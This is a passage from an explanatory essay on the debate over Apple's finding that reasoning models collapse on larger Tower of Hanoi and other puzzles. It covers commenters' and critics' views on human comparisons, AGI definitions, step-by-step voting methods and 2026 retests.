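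thomasahle conceded that some specialists could manage 20 digits but expected errors at 100, and bet that 95% of people would fail at 10 digits even for $100. That was why people had invented calculating machines. Jensson thought they had done so to save labour, not because they couldn't do the sums.

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, so it is comparable in length to the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle. A careful person can do it by checking each line. thomasahle is probably right about most people's first attempts, and Jensson is probably right about what they could do if it mattered. Under the Hanoi prompt, the models could check their work too.

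neoden raised a different objection in the thread on Marcus's second essay. Solving eight disks in one's head, with no way to write down the position, would be too hard for neoden, so was the comparison fair? RugnirViking replied that a model can refer back to the tokens it has already written, which is "essentially using a piece of paper". neoden disagreed: for a model, writing a token is the thinking itself, so its text is more like short-term memory.

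RugnirViking has the stronger argument. Text stays available to a model word for word, like notes on paper, while human short-term memory fades within seconds. The comparison is imperfect because a model may still misread or overlook something far back in a long text, but nothing stopped the models from writing down which disks were on each of the three pegs after every move.

In a line that thomasahle quoted, Marcus answered the comparison with humans: "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." This doesn't help decide whether models reason, although it is a reasonable demand on a product. If thinking requires an ability that humans lack, thomasahle argued, then human thinking is an illusion too.

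Goedecke, who relied most on the comparison with humans, argues that many people couldn't write out a thousand Hanoi moves correctly because they lack patience, not the ability to reason, and that someone who gets lost after ten steps has still reasoned. Even on smaller puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about how tedious the task was, often for a paragraph or two, before working through the moves. Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks it looks for a shortcut instead, so the test no longer measures the same skill.

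Goedecke also doubts that puzzles are a good proxy for reasoning ability, because AI companies train reasoning models on mathematics and code. He compares judging the models by puzzles to concluding that language models have stopped improving because their Petrarchan sonnets haven't got much better.

The argument about patience works for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing, where three pairs need only eleven moves. Goedecke accepts this, saying the best counterargument from readers was that the post focused on the Tower of Hanoi even though the models failed much sooner on other puzzles.

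### One move at a time

If long procedures are the problem, splitting them up is one remedy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model, without a code interpreter or other tools.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the new position, and an ordinary program passed the new position to the next call.

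The same program also held a vote on every move. It sampled answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With one error per thousand calls and no voting, the chance of making a million correct moves is practically zero. With a voting margin of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, also attributes the result to combining tiny subtasks with cross-checking.

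The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the errors weren't entirely independent. The model tended to repeat the same mistake on some moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Error rates rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens.

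Meyerson and colleagues also measured the error rate per move for different numbers of disks and found that it hardly changed. In Apple's experiment, where a model wrote the entire list of moves in one answer, accuracy per move seemed to fall as the puzzle grew. The likely cause is therefore the length of the answer, not the number of disks. This fits the view that the models have a correct method but make mistakes in carrying it out. It isn't evidence that they can find a method, because the researchers supplied one in every prompt. They say they wanted to test execution separately from insight.

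Splitting the task doesn't always work. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' staged Hanoi test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly better than Apple's models had. Two copies taking turns did worse, and in ten trials per size they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Neither setup used voting, and each request covered several moves, so a single mistake could still ruin the attempt.

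## From puzzle failures to AGI timelines

Much of the heat in the threads came from what the puzzle failures might mean for AGI. Commenters rarely spelled out the sceptical argument in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Reasoning models collapse on simple puzzles past a certain size.
2. The collapse reflects a limit of the method, not of one generation of models.
3. AGI needs the ability that the models lack.
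4. So AGI is not near.

Apple's experiments support the claim of a collapse, even after the corrections to their design, but they give much weaker evidence that the method itself is at fault. Shojaee and colleagues write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but they call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" in their limitations section. They also found that each model collapsed at its own threshold and that thinking delayed the collapse, so the limit can move. The models they tested all came out within a few months of each other, and showing that the method is at fault would require comparing several generations of models.

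"The Illusion of Thinking" contains no argument about what AGI requires and no forecast. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, namely that nothing else will soon supply what language models lack. Someone could agree that language models alone will never reach AGI and still expect it within a few years, from another kind of network or from a language model combined with other software.

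### Marcus's two essays

Marcus tried to show that the method is at fault. In "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?", he argues that neural networks generalise within their training distribution, the range of cases that resemble their training data, and tend to break down outside it. He has argued this since 1998, when he showed that multilayer perceptrons, ancestors of today's networks, failed at simple mathematics and sentence prediction outside that range. A year later, he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. He also cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who found that a model's written chain of thought doesn't always match what the model does.

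A weakness that has recurred for 27 years is better evidence against the method than one set of experiments, but the weakness has also shrunk. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus concedes that networks now handle unfamiliar cases somewhat better than in 1998, though he calls the problem "the whole ballgame". The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd example of an unfamiliar case, because eight disks follow the same rule as three and, as Marcus points out, code for the puzzle is freely available on the web.

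Marcus begins his argument about AGI with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957. If a billion-dollar system can't do the same, Marcus writes, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote". That comparison proves little, since people also do worse than such programs. His definition of AGI matters more. He thinks AGI should combine human adaptiveness with a computer's brute force and reliability, and by that definition a system that bungles long routines falls short.

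Marcus's conclusion is narrower than the headline. He denies that language models are a "direct route" to an AGI that could transform society for the good, but he gives no date for AGI. He expects language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, and he thinks other kinds of deep learning may do better, especially those that work well with symbols.

In "Seven replies", Marcus answers objections including those about human error, output length and code. He agrees that bigger models might do better and mentions a report that o3-pro could sometimes solve at least one of the puzzles. But he argues that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which task. A model that succeeds with six disks and fails with eight gives an illusion of mastery, so users have to test everything. This point about reliability is probably his best, whatever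 one thinks of AGI.

Other critics complained that Apple had only four examples. Marcus replied that dozens of earlier papers pointed the same way, and he predicted that "scores of papers" would reinforce the result. He asked those who called the findings old news why anyone still saw these models as "the royal road to AGI".

### Attacks on the messenger

Many of the replies on Hacker News were about Marcus. In the thread on his second essay, hiddencost complained that he had been wrong for decades, and mountainriver claimed that Marcus didn't know what a train-test split was (testing a model on data kept out of its training). Under the first essay, barrkel placed him in "the branch of AI that didn't work out", which builds systems from explicit symbols and rules.

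senko had read more of Marcus and gave him credit for calling out hype, and for warning about lawyers who paste invented cases into their filings. The trouble, for senko, was that a reader of those articles would never learn that language models might be useful. foldr disagreed, saying that Marcus accepts their uses and merely doubts that they are close to AGI. "A Knockout Blow" bears foldr out.

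NoahZuniga pointed out that none of the essay's arguments rest on Marcus's authority. That answers most of the attacks, although a poor forecasting record would be a reason to discount his forecasts. Commenters disagreed about his record. kadushka thought Marcus had been consistently wrong about progress and OpenAI's Sam Altman right so far, while foldr thought both sides had been right about some things and wrong about others.

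Commenters also questioned Apple's motives. krackers asked whether the company published such papers to excuse its failure to build language models into its software. rfv6723 noted that Apple had stuck with small on-device models even after ChatGPT came out. bird0861 suspected that Apple was betting on JEPA, a rival design that predicts abstract representations instead of tokens. Elsewhere, people dismissed the paper as an intern's work. Marcus replied that Shojaee was an intern but had shared the lead with Mirzadeh, who has a doctorate. Apple's motives might explain the paper's provocative title, but not why DeepSeek-R1 failed at nine disks.

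### Answers to the argument

Some commenters did answer the argument. In the thread on the first essay, lostmsu argued that AGI doesn't need the missing ability, because people also fail beyond a certain level of complexity and still count as generally intelligent.

golol went after the supposed limit of the method, predicting that larger models with better training would keep pushing the collapse further out. threeseed saw no evidence for this and thought that bigger models might already be bringing diminishing returns. golol pointed to the improvement from o1 to o3. energy123 cited the scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's size and training to its performance, and added that optimists had never denied the diminishing returns in them. Those laws mostly predict average error on text, though, so they don't tell anyone when a model will manage nine disks.

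jhbadger supplied a precedent. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, very simple neural networks, could not solve certain basic problems. Many researchers wrongly took the proof to cover neural networks in general, and by jhbadger's account the field lost a couple of decades to it. Apple's evidence is weaker than a proof, so the warning applies with more force.

ramblerman defended the paper as a "good takedown" of one particular belief, that AGI is around the corner and scaling alone will get there. Against that target it does have some force. Anyone who expects size to fix everything has to explain why models with the procedure in front of them still lost their way.

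### Which AGI?

In the thread on Marcus's second essay, FINDarkside wrote that AI at the level of an average human in every task is AGI by definition, and knew of no competing definition. simonw (Simon Willison) guessed there were about a dozen and quoted three. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Amazon's definition requires software that can teach itself. Google DeepMind's requires a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and Google DeepMind's researchers stress the ability to learn new skills.

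adastra22 set the bar much lower. A system that beats random chance in any field it was not trained on is AGI, and so "we have had full AGI for years now".

The puzzle results mean something different under each definition:

| Definition of AGI | Who used it | What a failure at eight disks implies |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance in any untrained field | adastra22 | Nothing, since AGI is already here |
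| Average human level in every task | FINDarkside | Little, unless the average person can do it |
| Better than humans at most valuable work | OpenAI, quoted by simonw | Little by itself, since workers may use software |
| Human adaptiveness with machine reliability | Marcus | The model is not AGI |

Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. FINDarkside accused him of confusing AGI with superintelligence, and by FINDarkside's definition of AGI the concession nearly settles the matter in the models' favour. Human error is irrelevant under Marcus's own definition, so both positions were consistent and neither refuted the other. ummonk drew a related and useful distinction between whether the models reason and whether they are on the way to AGI.

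### What commenters expected

In the main thread, actinium226 mocked people who had been saying "AGI just around the corner!" and compared the episode to the Gartner hype cycle, a consultancy's model in which disappointment follows inflated expectations. brookst replied that those predictions were only two years old, and that going from GPT-2 to AGI in ten years would still feel "insanely fast". georgemcbay recalled the "AI winters", when researchers felt sure of a breakthrough that never came.

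antics thought that Apple's researchers saw the models as "omniscient, but also dim-witted", and wanted to know whether this would last. If it does, the models end up as superhuman assistants, and the economy gets another round of software subscriptions, not a transformation. antics was describing this view without endorsing it, and doubted that the paper would move anyone. Optimists would go on seeing sharper models, and sceptics would go on crediting every gain to more knowledge.

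drodgers accepted the description and found it frightening. The models had become only a little less dim-witted in recent years, yet their practical abilities had improved greatly. One or two breakthroughs in reasoning might therefore produce AI that knows nearly everything and can out-plan people, at scale. drodgers allowed that the problem might be really hard, or need 100,000 times more computing power.

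The commenter roenxi thought the paper showed engineers what to work on next, and called the wall ahead "more of a low fence". Roenxi reasoned that machine learning can already solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the remaining problems looked easier than those already solved.

sigotirandolas, in the thread on Marcus's second essay, took nearly the opposite view. On this account models learn shortcuts and simple algorithms, backed by a huge store of compressed answers, and human reasoning needs far more computation than that. TeMPOraL objected that people do exactly the same and reach for pen and paper when it isn't enough. sigotirandolas replied that models know more than any human could memorise and still fail spectacularly at things people find easy, so it was wishful thinking to rule out a wait of 25 years or more.

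antics and drodgers start from the same picture of the models, and the futures they describe could hardly differ more. What separates them is how hard the missing piece will be to add, and Apple's experiments contain no information about that.

### Doubting the inference

Goedecke doesn't believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence, but he rejects the paper's puzzle failures as evidence for that view, partly because the thresholds at which models fail may not be fixed. He would be surprised if nobody could train or prompt a reasoning model to persist with a simple algorithm.

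Willison set aside the question of AGI. He cares whether the models have useful applications today, and finds reasoning models even more interesting when they can use tools. Marcus replied that the models being somewhat useful doesn't stop him from addressing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI".

The most thorough objection came from Lawrence Chan, whom the news site The Decoder places at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan treats the paper as the latest in 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. He writes that researchers making such claims tend to build a toy task, show that networks fail at it, and infer a general limit. Chan objects that reasoning isn't all or nothing. People catch balls using rules of thumb, without solving differential equations, so he thinks it's more useful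 to ask how far a system's rules of thumb carry over to tasks that matter.

He grants that AGI in Marcus's sense may require producing flawless lists of moves. But he argues that people have a general intelligence that doesn't require this, because they can notice when a program would do the job better and write one. He wants to know whether machines will surpass people at that kind of intelligence.

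Chan thinks a good critique should rest on a strong empirical trend or an applicable theorem. It should also address the reasons for optimism, such as the models' skill at writing code, and explain why the limit will survive researchers' efforts to remove it. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, but a claim about timelines needs it. GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020, and by mid-2025 models could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. Chan also names findings that would worry him, such as reliability leveling off far below that of humans.

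One of his footnotes supports the other side. Models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he used its usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", than when he wrote of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their chain of thought had not reached it. This looks like recall, and it fits Marcus's account of training distributions better than any of the Tower of Hanoi results do.

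### Retests in 2026

Three papers from early 2026 returned to Apple's puzzles, so Marcus's prediction of further papers was partly right.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that varied with the task. They take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to degrade gradually. But their paper also includes the formula for how errors accumulate, which undercuts that inference. On Tower of Hanoi, a solver that knows the method perfectly but makes an average of one error every 200 moves would succeed 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven and 8% with nine.

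*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. Models wrote the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi whose disks had random labels, which made a memorised solution much less useful. The number of disks stayed fixed and only the length of the answer varied. Accuracy still collapsed as the answers grew longer, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. For this puzzle, execution errors therefore look like a better explanation of the collapse than a failure to understand the task.

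In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who list both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL as affiliations, tried to reduce those slips. They supplied the winning strategy, allowed no tools and mostly asked for one move per call. This worked well for the Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare on every move. In Checker Jumping, errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. Some models got these wrong more than half the time, and voting can't fix a mistake that most of the answers share.

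Their remedy accepts a move at once if several samples agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the votes come from those longer sequences. Looking ahead gives it a chance to notice that a move leads nowhere. GPT-5.2, running at low reasoning effort, solved these shares of the puzzles:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call, with voting | With lookahead |
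|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, the model failed every 15-checker puzzle but solved nearly every 16-checker one, which is hard to explain by a single limit on complexity. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so the errors don't come from an obstacle common to the whole method. The models Apple tested had collapsed at about four checkers of each colour, but they had to find the strategy themselves and write the whole list of moves in one answer.

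This work still gives sceptics about scaling some support. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier research in which larger models got better at single steps without closing the gap between doing the steps separately and doing them in sequence. They conclude that reliable long execution doesn't emerge from scale alone. All three papers appeared by April 2026, so they don't show how long a move list later models can write in one answer without tools.
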